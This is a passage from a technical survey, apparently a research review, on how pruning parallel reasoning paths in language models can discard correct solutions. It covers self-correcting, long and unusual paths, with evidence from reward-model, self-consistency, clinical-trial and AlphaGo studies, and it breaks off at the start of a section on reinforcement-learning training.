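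Their alternative chooses the set of paths most likely to contain a correct one. Suppose prefixes A and B each have a 60% chance of success but always succeed or fail together, while C has a 50% chance, independent of A and B. Keeping A and B gives a 60% chance of at least one correct answer. Keeping A and C gives an 80% chance, even though C has the lowest score.

To estimate such dependence, they give each prefix i a hidden score

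Z(i) = q(i) + h(i)·f + m(i),

and treat the path as correct if the score is positive. Here q(i) is the predicted quality of the prefix, h(i) is a vector that summarises its activations and m(i) is its own random noise. The random vector f is the same for every prefix on a problem, so prefixes with similar activations tend to succeed or fail together. The chance that every path in a kept set S fails is then

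L(S) = E[ ∏ Φ(−(q(i) + h(i)·f)) ],

where the product runs over the paths in S and the average E is over f.

The method approximates L(S) and repeatedly adds the prefix that lowers this approximation most. The first choice depends mainly on quality. After that, the method penalizes candidates that resemble the prefixes already chosen, so variety counts for more as the set grows. This procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible approximate coverage, but that guarantee does not extend to real coverage if the model of dependence is wrong.

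The method had higher coverage than random pruning on all eight models whenever it kept two or more paths. When it kept four, it beat the probe by about 3 points on two DeepSeek models. Salmani and colleagues say its advantage is limited when it keeps more paths because the prefixes contain only weak information about correctness.

Pruning once thus seems much less harmful than the repeated pruning that Yu and colleagues studied, since the differences from random were a few points here instead of 20 to 40. The number of checks may not be the only reason, because the newer study also used different models and scorers. The older finding that the highest-ranked prefixes can be a poor set, even when each one looks good individually, still applies.

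### Saving votes before pruning

Park and colleagues reduce the damage by recording answers before discarding any paths. Their system starts 32 paths and checks them at 6,000, 10,000 and 14,000 tokens. If a path has already given a final answer, the system counts that answer as a vote and ends the path. It ranks the rest by how often they use 21 phrases associated with hesitation, such as "wait" and "perhaps", and keeps the two thirds that use them least.

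On four mathematics benchmarks with six models, the vote was correct 94.5% of the time with pruning and 94.4% of the time when all 32 paths finished. The two votes differed in correctness in only 20 of 3,600 cases. Pruning reduced total computation by 28.8% and cut attention computation, the part that grows with the square of a path's length, by about half.

Correct paths kept 87% of their votes, a false-prune rate of 13%. After voting, this loss had almost no effect on accuracy, and most of the difference between scorers disappeared too. Accuracy was still 94.4% when the system counted early answers and then pruned at random. Five sixths of the cases came from MATH500, where the models usually agree on the right answer, so losing a few votes usually doesn't change the result.

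Pruning sometimes helped on difficult problems. In the 121 cases where at least one path, but no more than a quarter of the paths, was correct, the vote's accuracy rose from 23% to 29%. A correct answer that only a few paths reach can win the vote once long wrong paths are removed.

The benefit of pruning depends on moderate settings. On AIME problems, keeping only a third of the unfinished paths at each check lowered accuracy from 75.0% with the full vote to 71.1%. Without the early count, accuracy fell to 67.5%. Pruning was also mildly harmful when the system started with only eight paths. In one comparison of four schedules, checking at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens gave the worst results. Park and colleagues also tested pruning by text similarity, which lowered the vote's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 69.4% to 61.7%.

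For code, Park and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off. They ran the same six models on programming problems and tested every surviving program:

| | All 32 paths | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of programs that pass | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| Problems with at least one passing program | 66.9% | 64.1% |

Average accuracy rose for every model, though only very slightly for one, and coverage fell for every model. Coverage fell most for Qwen3-4B, from 76.9% to 72.4%, while its average accuracy rose from 49.2% to 51.8%. Coverage could not have risen, because the comparison is with the full set. Without a result for random pruning, we cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the hesitation signal.

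With pruning, a system that returns any program that passes its tests would have solved about 4% fewer problems and used 57% less attention computation.

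## Correct paths that start badly or take long

Pruning is more likely to stop a correct path if it looks weak early on or is still running when others have finished. Three kinds of correct path fit this description, and different pruning rules harm each kind.

| Correct path | How it looks part-way | Rules most likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an error and later corrects it | Contains a wrong step, doubt or a retraction | Scores based on the worst step; thresholds on confidence or hesitation |
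| Depends on evidence that arrives late | No better than the wrong paths | Early or frequent ranking against other paths |
| Is sound throughout but long | Good but unfinished | Length limits; stopping all paths once a few have finished |

### Errors that the model later corrects

Some process reward models treat a reasoning path as failed once it contains an error. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents one whose score drops at the first error and stays low for the incorrect steps that follow. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a reward model on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. The paper acknowledges that the principle fails when a model can backtrack, because a later step may repair an earlier mistake. As a conceptual extension, it suggests removing the steps the model has retracted and scoring only the rest.

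Training labels can also count corrected errors against a path. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a completion that reaches the right answer by revising an earlier step counts as a failure for that step. This makes sense for judging whether the step was right, but it understates the completion value. If a prefix ends in a mistake and four of ten completions reach the right answer by correcting it, the completion value is 0.4 but the label is zero.

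It matters how often models recover from a bad start. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 reasoning paths from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for each of 38 AIME questions that the model solved only some of the time. They cut each path after its first reasoning step, made the model answer immediately, and compared that answer with the one from the full path.

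| Share of paths that solve the question | Full path correct if first answer right | Full path correct if first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 56.7% | 14.0% |
| 33–67% | 80.2% | 43.9% |
| Over 67% | 97.2% | 63.9% |
| All questions | 79.7% | 39.7% |

A wrong first answer is evidence that a path will fail, but stopping every such path would discard many correct solutions on hard questions. If one path in five succeeds on a question in the top row, about 14% of the paths have a right first answer, and the 86% with a wrong one produce 60% of the successes. Some paths with a wrong first answer may contain no error, because the model had to guess before it had finished reasoning.

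Liao and colleagues also planted errors. They took a model's own correct conclusion, deleted the statement of the answer, changed its other mentions by 1 or 10, and had the model continue reasoning. Three models with 30 to 235 billion parameters still reached the right answer 75–86% of the time, while four smaller ones did so 29–64% of the time. The planted text contained mostly sound reasoning, which may have made recovery easier. When the models continued from their own first steps instead, the gap in accuracy persisted as models grew.

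Early scores were still useful for pruning. When the system finished only the 16 best-scored of 64 prefixes, each 512 tokens long, the vote stayed within about one point of the full vote for six models. With 16 random paths, it fell about two points below the full vote. On programming problems, the selected paths also had higher coverage than the same number of random ones.

Self-correction is a poor reason to stop a path. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 paths by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model rated every line from 0 to 100 for how strongly it reconsidered earlier work. Between 77% and 84% of correct paths had at least one line rated 50 or more, compared with about 98% of wrong paths. A rule that stopped a path at the first such line would lose about four fifths of the correct paths.

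The timing of reversals was more informative. The first serious reversal typically came after about 2,100 to 2,500 words in correct paths, compared with 3,500 in wrong paths. Reversals also continued late in wrong paths. On the 2024 problems, 21–25% of lines in the last twentieth of a wrong path were at least mild reversals, compared with 4–5% in correct paths.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built a stopping rule from these patterns. At 2,000 words, it lets any path with fewer than two reversals continue. On the 2024 problems, it stopped 22% of paths, and the remaining paths were 73.5% accurate, compared with 73.2% without any stopping. On the 2025 problems, it stopped 27%, and accuracy was 64.5% with or without the rule. Stopping paths at that point did not lower accuracy, but by this measure the rule did no better than stopping the same number of paths at random.

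### Shorter paths are usually better

The case against slow paths is strong on average. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four models answer each question 20 times. They then compared the shortest, the longest and a random path for the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the result. On three mathematics competitions, the accuracies were:

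| Model | Shortest path | Random path | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

They turned this into a method that starts many paths, waits for three to finish, stops the rest, and takes a vote among those three. It beat a vote over all the paths at every computing budget they tested.

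Hard questions still needed longer reasoning. For LN-Super-49B, correct paths on the hardest third of the mathematics questions averaged 12,400 tokens, while wrong paths on the easiest third averaged 11,100. For R1-32B, the averages were 14,400 and 13,700. A single length limit for all questions would therefore tend to stop correct paths on hard questions before wrong paths on easy ones. On the hardest third of the science questions in GPQA Diamond, correct paths were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models.

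### Problems with only long solutions

Comparing paths within each problem and then averaging across problems can favour short paths even if some problems have only long solutions. Suppose that on 27 of 30 problems the shortest path is right 80% of the time and the longest 40%. On the other three, the shortest path is always wrong and the longest is right half the time. Overall, the shortest path is right 72% of the time and the longest 41%, but a system that always used the shortest path would never solve those three problems.

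In tests by Hassid and colleagues on AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's shortest path was right 66.7% of the time and a random path 72.3%, so on some problems the shortest path was wrong when longer ones were often right. The comparison left out paths that had not finished by 32,768 tokens, because these often end in endless loops. It therefore could not show the benefit of long paths on problems whose correct solutions all exceed that length.

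A path that never finishes may still have reached the correct answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), this was often true of unfinished paths from models compressed by removing some of their weights. A system with a length limit could recover some of these successes by asking for an answer when a path hits the limit.

Stronger evidence comes from the length limits that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested as a baseline. They dropped every path longer than the limit and reported the accuracy of the rest:

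| Limit in words | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 64.5% |
| 12,000 | 80.6% | 71.7% |
| 8,000 | 71.9% | 54.4% |
| 5,000 | 45.7% | 35.9% |
| 2,000 | 10.0% | 6.7% |

The collapse makes sense if the reported figures are averages over problems, with a score of zero for any problem that has no path within the word limit. It is otherwise hard to explain, because correct paths were much shorter than wrong ones. On the 2025 problems, half of the correct paths had fewer than about 6,400 words. The 8,000-word limit kept 38.5% of all paths, so at least 84% of those kept must have been correct, far above the reported 54.4%. The results at 2,000 words are exactly 3 and 2 problems out of 30, which fits this explanation.

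If this reading is right, the 8,000-word limit greatly improved the average surviving path but eliminated all 100 paths for as many as 13 of the 30 problems in 2025. A researcher who pooled the surviving paths would see the improvement but miss the problems that had none left.

### When the evidence arrives late

A correct path can also look no better than its rivals for most of its length. In web research, for example, an agent's confidence may stay low until one search settles the question. *EviTrack* isolates this problem in a simulation without language models. A hidden value starts near zero and drifts towards +3 or −3 over 200 steps. While the value is within 2 of zero, the observations depend only on its square, so positive and negative explanations fit equally well. Beyond that range, the observations reveal its sign.

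The system keeps 32 hypotheses about the value's course. At each step, it tries two continuations of every hypothesis and keeps the better one, so the hypotheses never compete with each other. The correct sign had 51% of the total weight before the evidence arrived, about what chance would give, and 98.7% afterwards. A standard method that discards low-weight hypotheses and copies high-weight ones reached only 58.4%. Frequently ranking all the hypotheses against each other also prevented recovery, and results improved steadily as the rankings became rarer.

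Frequent ranking does this damage because the scores differ mainly by chance before the evidence arrives. Each round removes some hypotheses and multiplies others, until all the survivors may share one sign, which is as likely to be wrong as right. Correct reasoning paths can be lost in the same way. If the scores carry no information, a check that keeps half of the paths loses half of the correct ones on average, and three such checks lose seven eighths.

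Selection still helped in the simulation. With 64 hypotheses and no selection, the correct sign received 91.2% of the weight, but only 80.6% when the evidence came latest. Choosing between continuations of the same hypothesis was useful, while making rival hypotheses compete too soon caused the harm. The simulation used exact probabilities for scoring, which no reasoning system has.

In *Early-Stopping Thresholds for ES-HyperNEAT*, Claret, Gygax and colleagues (2026) measured how many runs that start slowly but improve later are lost to an early check. They studied a different kind of search, an evolutionary algorithm that designs neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, with up to 17 generations per run. They stopped a run after three generations if its median score so far was 0.14 or less, where guessing gives 0.1. They then ran 90 of the stopped runs to completion.

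The rule had stopped eight of the 83 successful runs in the test, or 9.6%, while saving 42% of the computation. However, the test included about equal numbers of stopped and completed runs. If the rule stopped three quarters of all runs in normal use, it would lose about 24% of successes at the same error rates.

The rule did much worse when Claret and colleagues applied it to 824 runs from the late stage of an earlier search, after the search had settled on promising settings. Slow starters were more common among these runs. The rule kept only 31% of the top fifth of runs and would have stopped the best one. A pruning threshold set on ordinary problems could fail in the same way on problems where good solutions develop slowly.

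### Treatments that work after a delay

Some treatments, including many immunotherapies for cancer, take months to show a benefit, so an early futility analysis can be badly misleading. Patients join the trial over time, so most of the data at the interim analysis come from early in treatment, before the drug works. If statisticians calculate conditional power from the current trend, they assume the rest of the trial will show as little benefit as the start.

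Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLEX-CP-DT*, simulated a drug that reduces flare-ups of a disease by 25% over a year. It does nothing in the first four months, reduces flare-ups by 20% in the next four and by 55% in the last four. The trial stops if conditional power is below 20%. The usual method assumes a constant effect, while theirs lets the effect change between periods. The methods wrongly stopped these shares of trials:

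| Patients with 24 weeks of data | Constant effect assumed | Changing effect allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 30% |
| 40% | 48% | 21% |
| 50% | 41% | 15% |

When the drug worked from the start, the more flexible method wrongly stopped 14% of trials at the earliest analysis, only slightly more than the usual method's 11%. Simply excluding patients with less than nine months of data was a worse remedy. It reduced wrongful stops from 55% to 34% when the drug's effect was delayed, but raised them from 11% to 27% when the effect was immediate, because so little data remained.

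Wang and colleagues also modelled a real trial of brensocatib, a drug for the lung disease bronchiectasis. The treated and placebo groups had similar numbers of flare-ups until week 20, but treatment had reduced them by about 20% by the end. In simulations based on that trial, analysing the results once 30% of patients had 24 weeks of data wrongly stopped the trial 34% of the time with the usual method and 24% with theirs. Waiting until 30% had 52 weeks of data reduced these figures to 15% and 9%, a larger improvement than switching methods gave.

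Another remedy uses experts' beliefs about the delay. Salsbury, Oakley and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions*, compared two futility rules, each of which stopped about 69% of trials of a useless drug. For a drug that starts to work after three months, the standard rule stopped 15.3% of trials, and the rule based on expert beliefs stopped 5.5%. Many of those trials would have failed anyway. Of the trials that would otherwise have succeeded, the standard rule stopped about 4.7% and the expert-based rule about 1%. The simulated delay matched the experts' central estimate, so the advantage would probably shrink if their estimate were wrong.

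### Later checks, progress and pausing

The simplest remedy is to make the first check later. Salsbury and colleagues choose the timing by simulating trials and finding when the predicted chance of success usually becomes very low or very high. This chance was below 10% or above 90% in 29% of trials after a fifth of the planned events, and in 60% after half. Someone designing a pruning rule can similarly run paths to the end and find the earliest point at which scores separate correct from wrong attempts at the same problem.

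How early a path can be judged depends on the signal used. Liao and colleagues found that 256 tokens were too few for their reward model but 512 were enough. In *Tracing the Traces* (2025), measures of how a model's internal state changes reached an AUROC above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens and generally improved with more text. The designer should also examine long correct paths separately, since shorter ones may dominate the average. Delaying the check still does not protect a path if its decisive evidence appears after the check.

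Thresholds can also depend on progress, as they do under a spending function that saves most of its error budget for late checks. Slow paths then need the separate limit on losses described earlier. But token count is a crude measure of progress. When a model abandons an approach, the earlier scores describe work that no longer matters, so the system could restart the running average at that point. Restarting it would resemble letting a drug's effect change between periods, but none of these studies tested this on reasoning paths.

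Length limits can adapt to the problem as well. The method of Hassid and colleagues gives hard problems more time because it waits for three paths to finish, but it fails when the three quickest answers are all wrong. If the system can test answers, it could instead wait until one passes before stopping the other paths.

Pausing a path instead of deleting it protects all three kinds of correct path. The system can save the prefix as text, which takes very little space, and rebuild the key-value cache if it resumes the path. Claret and colleagues point to methods in their field that return computation to candidates that improve late.

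Resuming stopped paths only on unsolved problems can take a moderate number of tokens. In the test by Bi and colleagues described earlier, finishing all 64 paths took 782,000 tokens per question, and finishing only eight took 204,000. Suppose those eight solve 80% of the problems, and the system resumes the other 56 paths only on the remaining 20%. The average is then about 320,000 tokens per question, or 41% of the number needed to finish every path, with the same coverage. The real average would be somewhat higher, because paths on hard problems tend to be longer. The scheme also needs a reliable way to check answers, to identify which problems remain unsolved.

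## Correct paths that are unusual

Pruning can also remove a correct path because few other paths resemble it. A path can be unusual because the model was unlikely to generate it, because it differs from the scorer's training examples, or because it leads to an answer that few other paths reach.

Suppose a model attempts a geometry problem 64 times and uses coordinates in 60 of them. A path that uses a reflection instead is improbable for the model, but its answer is in the majority if most of the other paths reach it too. If most of the coordinate solutions share a sign error and three avoid it, the answer those three reach is in the minority, even though each of their steps is ordinary. If the scorer was trained only on short school-level solutions, all 64 paths may be unlike its training data.

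None of these is the same as being new to human experts. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research proposals, rewarding proposals that were feasible, relevant and far from earlier work. Training widened the range of research directions by 27.8%. Raising the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more frequent, did not teach the models when a creative departure is useful. After such training, a model may readily write proposals far from the literature, so an idea can be new to experts without being improbable for the model.

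### Steps the scorer has seldom seen

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, tested whether process reward models judge some kinds of reasoning better than others. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems, had GPT-4o plant an error of a chosen type in each, and sorted the resulting 2,995 paths into six reasoning patterns. Their score averages how well a model identifies correct steps and how well it identifies wrong ones, and random guessing gets 50. The best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, got 68 overall. Averaging its results over the error types in each pattern gives:

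| Reasoning pattern | Score | Average position of the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Integration (combining conclusions) | 79 | Step 7.2 |
| Deduction | 71 | Step 5.4 |
| Verification | 66 | Step 6.9 |
| Transformation (restating the problem) | 60 | Step 1.5 |
| Regather (collecting relevant facts) | 59 | Step 3.1 |
| Decomposition (splitting the problem) | 57 | Step 3.0 |

Li and colleagues suggest that training data contain too few examples of the rarer patterns, such as decomposition, but they did not count the patterns in that data. The low scores could also result from how early the errors occur. The three patterns with the lowest scores have the earliest errors, which leave more wrong steps after them, and this scorer misses most wrong steps. These wrong steps make up about half of all steps for transformation and a quarter for integration. The low scores therefore do not show that the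 scorer rejects correct steps in rarer patterns more often.

Some scorers reject many correct steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 91% of correct steps, MathShepherd 73% and Skywork-PRM-7B only 23%. With a fixed threshold, Skywork-PRM-7B would stop nearly every path. MathShepherd tended to report errors earlier than they occurred, which suggests that it flags correct steps near the start of a path. Li and colleagues warn that such aggressive detection can end correct paths too early. These figures cover all correct steps, and no comparison measures the unusual ones separately.

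A scorer can also cause a system to drop an unusual path without rejecting it, by scoring another path higher. Agrawal and colleagues argue that process reward models learn to reward fluency and local plausibility. If a scorer gives 0.7 to a correct but unfamiliar step and 0.9 to a fluent but wrong one, a system that keeps only the higher-scoring path drops the correct one.

### Sound ideas that the labelling model cannot finish

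Many scorers learn from labels made by sampling continuations. A labelling model tries to finish the solution from each step, and the step's label depends on how often it succeeds. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses eight attempts per step. A "hard" label marks the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer, and a "soft" label is the share of attempts that do.

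A sound idea can get a low label because the labelling model rarely reaches the correct answer from it. If that model succeeds from a sound step only 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and the hard label marks the step as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also removed every step after the first one labelled wrong. The scorer's training data may therefore include an unfamiliar idea marked as an error but omit the later steps that developed it successfully.

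Zhang and colleagues compared these labels with those of an AI judge that read each step, using the same 860,000 training solutions. They then measured how often the resulting scorers accepted solutions in which every step was correct:

| Benchmark | Labels from an AI judge | Labels from sampled continuations |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 99% | 91% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 95% | 72% |
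| OlympiadBench | 97% | 41% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 95% | 54% |

On the two olympiad sets, the scorer trained on the judge's labels also found about twice as many of the errors in wrong solutions, so leniency does not explain the judge's advantage. A scorer trained on a smaller set of human labels accepted 86% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions.

The bias does not always take this form. A scorer trained on the public Math-Shepherd data, which also uses sampled continuations, accepted nearly everything, including 95% of correct Omni-MATH solutions, and located only 4% of the errors. The comparison also varies problem difficulty, not how unusual the solutions are, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure its effect on unusual ideas.

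Labels used for pruning should predict whether a path will succeed, so a low label on a sound step can be correct. If the labelling model can complete a sound idea only 5% of the time and will also continue the path, the correct completion value is 0.05. The label is misleading when a stronger model, or one with a higher token limit, will continue the path.

Zhang and colleagues improved their scorer by keeping only the solutions for which the AI judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the error was. Trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the original, the scorer found errors as well as one trained on the judge's labels. The filter should remove many sound steps that were mislabeled, but it does not correct their labels, so the scorer still does not learn that such steps can be right.

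### Improbable text and low confidence

Whether a confidence rule penalises improbable text depends on its formula. Pham and colleagues' monitor uses an agent's ten least probable tokens at each step, so an unlikely choice can count against a run immediately. Fu and colleagues' token confidence measures only how concentrated the model's predictions are, regardless of which token it then draws. If the model gives a 99% chance to continuing with coordinates and 1% to "Alternatively", confidence at that position is equally high whichever it draws.

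The rule penalizes an unusual approach only if the model is less certain how to continue after choosing it. Such uncertainty seems likely, but a rare idea can also lead to a short argument that the model completes with confidence. The rule averages over a 2,048-token window, and 200 uncertain tokens are only about a tenth of that, so the rule is mainly a risk to unusual paths on which the model stays uncertain for a long time.

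### Removing paths that disagree

Some rules are designed to remove paths whose answers are in the minority. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) probes 64 paths every 500 tokens by interrupting them, making each give an answer, and recording the most common one. It stops a path if its answer differs from the most common answer at k probes in a row, and the paper's sensitivity tests set k between 8 and 12. It also ends all the paths once the most common answer has stayed the same for a set number of probes.

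Zheng and colleagues found that early majorities are often unstable and wrong, so they don't stop any paths during a warm-up of 12 or 15 probes (6,000 or 7,500 tokens). Without the warm-up, the smallest model's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 25.8% to 23.5%. But the formula still counts disagreement during the warm-up. With k = 8 and a 12-probe warm-up, the system can stop a path at 6,000 tokens because of answers the path gave from 2,500 tokens onward.

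With each of four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the method used 22–26% fewer tokens than a full vote. Average accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less for three of the models and fell from 47.0% to 45.1% for the other. These results show little about unusual correct answers, because an answer reached by only a small minority of paths loses the vote whether or not those paths finish. Pruning can hurt the vote only when it removes paths whose answer would later have become the most common.

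The effect is different if the system can check answers, because one correct path can then be enough to solve a problem. A lone correct path that disagrees with the others for long enough is always stopped, whereas stopping half of the paths at random would keep it half of the time. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy but not coverage (the share of problems for which at least one path is correct), so the number of problems lost in this way is unknown.

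*Slim-SC* gives a reason to distrust rules that remove outliers. It examined pairs of very similar paths from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA Diamond. Both paths were wrong in 45% of these pairs and both were correct in 30%. About 59% of the model's single attempts were right, so two random attempts at the same question would both be correct more often than both wrong, by about 18 percentage points. Wrong paths therefore seem to resemble each other more than correct ones do, and a path unlike the others is not especially suspicious.

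### Removing duplicates instead

Slim-SC removes near-duplicate paths to preserve variety. Its premise is that similar paths nearly always reach the same answer. However, 25% of the similar pairs on GPQA combined a correct path with a wrong one. Deleting one path at random from such a pair loses the correct one half of the time.

An experiment with QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 compared several ways of choosing which paths to remove:

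| Rule | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 83.3% |
| Remove one of two similar paths (two versions) | 82.2% and 84.4% |
| Remove a random path | 77.8% |
| Remove one of the two least similar paths | 74.4% |

The paper concludes that diversity is crucial, but the evidence is weak. Removing random paths and removing the least similar ones gave results that differed by one problem out of 30, and accuracy when removing the least similar paths varied by about eight points between runs. The rules probably also removed different numbers of paths, because those two rules removed one at every step, while the similarity rule acted only when two paths were very alike. One version of the similarity rule used 104,000 tokens per question, compared with 105,000 without pruning, so it can hardly have pruned at all.

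*DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a 4-billion-parameter judge to detect duplicate paths by reading the beginnings of two paths and predicting whether their answers will match. In the paper's data, about 80% of pairs ended in the same answer. At its best setting, the judge recognised 82% of the pairs with different answers and would treat the other 18% as duplicates. It also wrongly separated 20% of the pairs with the same answer.

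The system uses these predictions to group the paths. It finishes up to 20 paths from the largest group and chooses the final answer by a vote among them, so it discards the paths in smaller groups. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, this raised accuracy from 80% to 90% while using 91% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 paths. On GPQA, accuracy fell by two to three points for the two models with results.

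Tu and colleagues also tested a version that finishes one path from every group, which gives unusual paths a much better chance. The table shows its results for Qwen3-32B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The last column is estimated by dividing the reported tokens by the average length of a full path.

| Similarity above which paths share a group | Problems with a correct path | Paths finished per problem |
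|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29 | About 5.5 |
| 0.63 | 29 | About 5 |
| 0.5 | 21 | About 3 |
| 0.25 | 21 | About 1 |

When it merged paths too readily, the system lost every correct path for eight problems between thresholds of 0.63 and 0.5. On AIME 2024, however, the same version solved 28 of 30 problems at every setting, even when it finished only about one path per problem. A vote among all 512 paths solved 26. Luck may therefore account for much of the variation. Tu and colleagues give no results for the same number of randomly chosen paths, so five random paths might have done as well as five from different groups.

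### Two improbable moves in Go

The best-known examples of good but improbable choices come from the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, a leading professional. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost.

The figure describes human play, not the value of the move, and AlphaGo used separate networks for the two. Google DeepMind says the policy network selects moves and first learned from thousands of expert games, while the value network predicts the winner. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, the policy network makes the search narrower and the value network makes it shallower.

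At each position, the search tries the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average estimated value so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, N is the number of simulations from this position, n is the number of those simulations that tried this move, and c is a constant. For an untried move, the second term is cP√N. If P is 1 in 10,000, this term is 0.01c after 10,000 simulations and 0.1c after a million. The search therefore delays trying an improbable move but does not rule it out. Once it has tried the move, a high Q can outweigh a low P.

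In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability. A rule that deleted every move with a probability below 1 in 1,000 would have removed it before the search could estimate that value.

Google credits move 78 with winning the game for Lee but does not explain how AlphaGo's search treated it. A common explanation is that the search barely examined the move because it seemed so unlikely. This fits the formula, which gives a move with a low P few simulations unless early estimates of its value are high, but it is still an inference. The two moves also do not show how often improbable moves are good, because people tend to forget the many bad ones.

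### How to test whether pruning removes novel solutions

No published experiment seems to have measured whether pruning removes novel correct solutions more often than ordinary ones. The study by Kargupta and colleagues does not involve pruning, and a research proposal has no correct answer, so it can't be used to measure false prunes. Studies of pruning generally record whether answers are correct, but not how the paths reached them.

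A suitable experiment would use problems that have several known solution methods and proofs that a computer can check. Researchers would run many paths on each problem to the end and record the score of every prefix. Experts who cannot see the scores would then sort the correct solutions by method and mark any that are new to them. The researchers would also measure the three other kinds of unusualness: how improbable the text was for the model, how far the prefix was from the scorer's training examples, and how many other paths shared its interim answer.

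Researchers could compare the false-prune rates of common and rare methods on the same problem. Rare methods may take longer or be harder to finish, so the comparison should match paths by length and by chance of success, estimated from extra continuations of each prefix. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a reasonable response to a low chance of success for a bias against novelty.

If pruning removes 10% of correct paths that use common methods and 20% of those that use rare ones, researchers need about 200 paths of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If rare methods account for 1% of correct paths, researchers would have to collect about 20,000 correct paths to get 200 that use rare methods.

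### How 95% recall can lose an entire type

As noted earlier, a rule with 95% success recall can still stop every correct path of a type that makes up 5% of the total. That is the extreme case, but a moderate difference in scores can also do serious damage. Suppose the scores of correct paths follow bell curves of equal width, and the unusual 5% score lower on average. A single threshold that loses 5% of all successes then has these effects:

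| How much lower unusual correct paths score | Common successes lost | Unusual successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 5% | 5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 4% | 23% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.5% | 52% |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.2% | 77% |

A designer can prevent this by setting each group's threshold from that group's own successes. The main drawback is that certifying 95% recall requires 59 successes from each group. If a group supplies 5% of the successes and the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, collecting its 59 successes takes about 11,800 full attempts.

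How much extra computation separate thresholds require depends on how well the scorer separates correct from wrong paths within the unusual group. In the example with a difference of two standard deviations between the groups, suppose unusual paths make up 30% of the wrong ones. If correct paths score two standard deviations above wrong paths in both groups, separate thresholds stop 64% of wrong paths, compared with 66% for a single threshold. The difference is small because the threshold for common paths can be stricter. If scores do not distinguish correct from wrong paths in the unusual group, separate thresholds stop 46% of wrong paths, compared with 52% for a single threshold.

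The system must also recognise the group at the check, before it knows the outcome. At that point it can measure token probability, distance from the scorer's training examples and disagreement with other paths, but usually not novelty to experts. It cannot separately protect a type of path that nobody thought to define.

### Reserving places for unusual paths

A system that keeps a fixed number of paths can reserve some places for unusual ones. For example, it might keep eight of 64 paths, choosing six by score and two because they differ from those six. The closest tested method is the version by Tu and colleagues that finishes one path from each group, although it fills every place this way and does not use quality scores.

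The benefit depends on how the system fills the reserved places. Suppose the only correct path is not among the top six. Filling the two reserved places at random from the other 58 paths would include it 3.4% of the time. Now suppose the system sorts those 58 paths into five groups and picks one path at random from each of two random groups. It would include the correct path 40% of the time if that path were alone in its group, but only 4% of the time if it shared the group with nine wrong ones, which is hardly better than choosing at random from all 58.

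Places reserved for unusual paths take computation from the paths with the next-highest scores, which may have been more likely to succeed. Reserved places are most useful when the system can test answers, because a single unusual path will usually be outvoted when the system picks the most common answer.

Keeping some paths at random protects types of correct path that nobody anticipated. If the system lets a random 10% of the paths marked for pruning run to the end, every correct path has at least a 10% chance of surviving, however low its score. The system must make this draw once per path, because a fresh 10% draw at each of three checks would cut the chance to 0.1%. If a problem has 20 correct paths of a type that the scorer always marks for pruning, at least one survives 88% of the time, but if it has only one, the system loses it 90% of the time.

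## Training on the paths that survive

If a system wrongly prunes a reasoning path while answering a question, it loses that path. During training, the same mistake can also affect every path the model writes later, because developers use the surviving paths to update the model.

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program rewards each attempt, for example with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then makes the tokens of better attempts more likely and those of worse attempts less likely. Generating the attempts takes about 70% of training time in the profiles cited in *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al.,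 2026), a batch often cannot finish until its longest attempt does, but stopping attempts early can change what the model learns.

### One group of eight attempts

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage,

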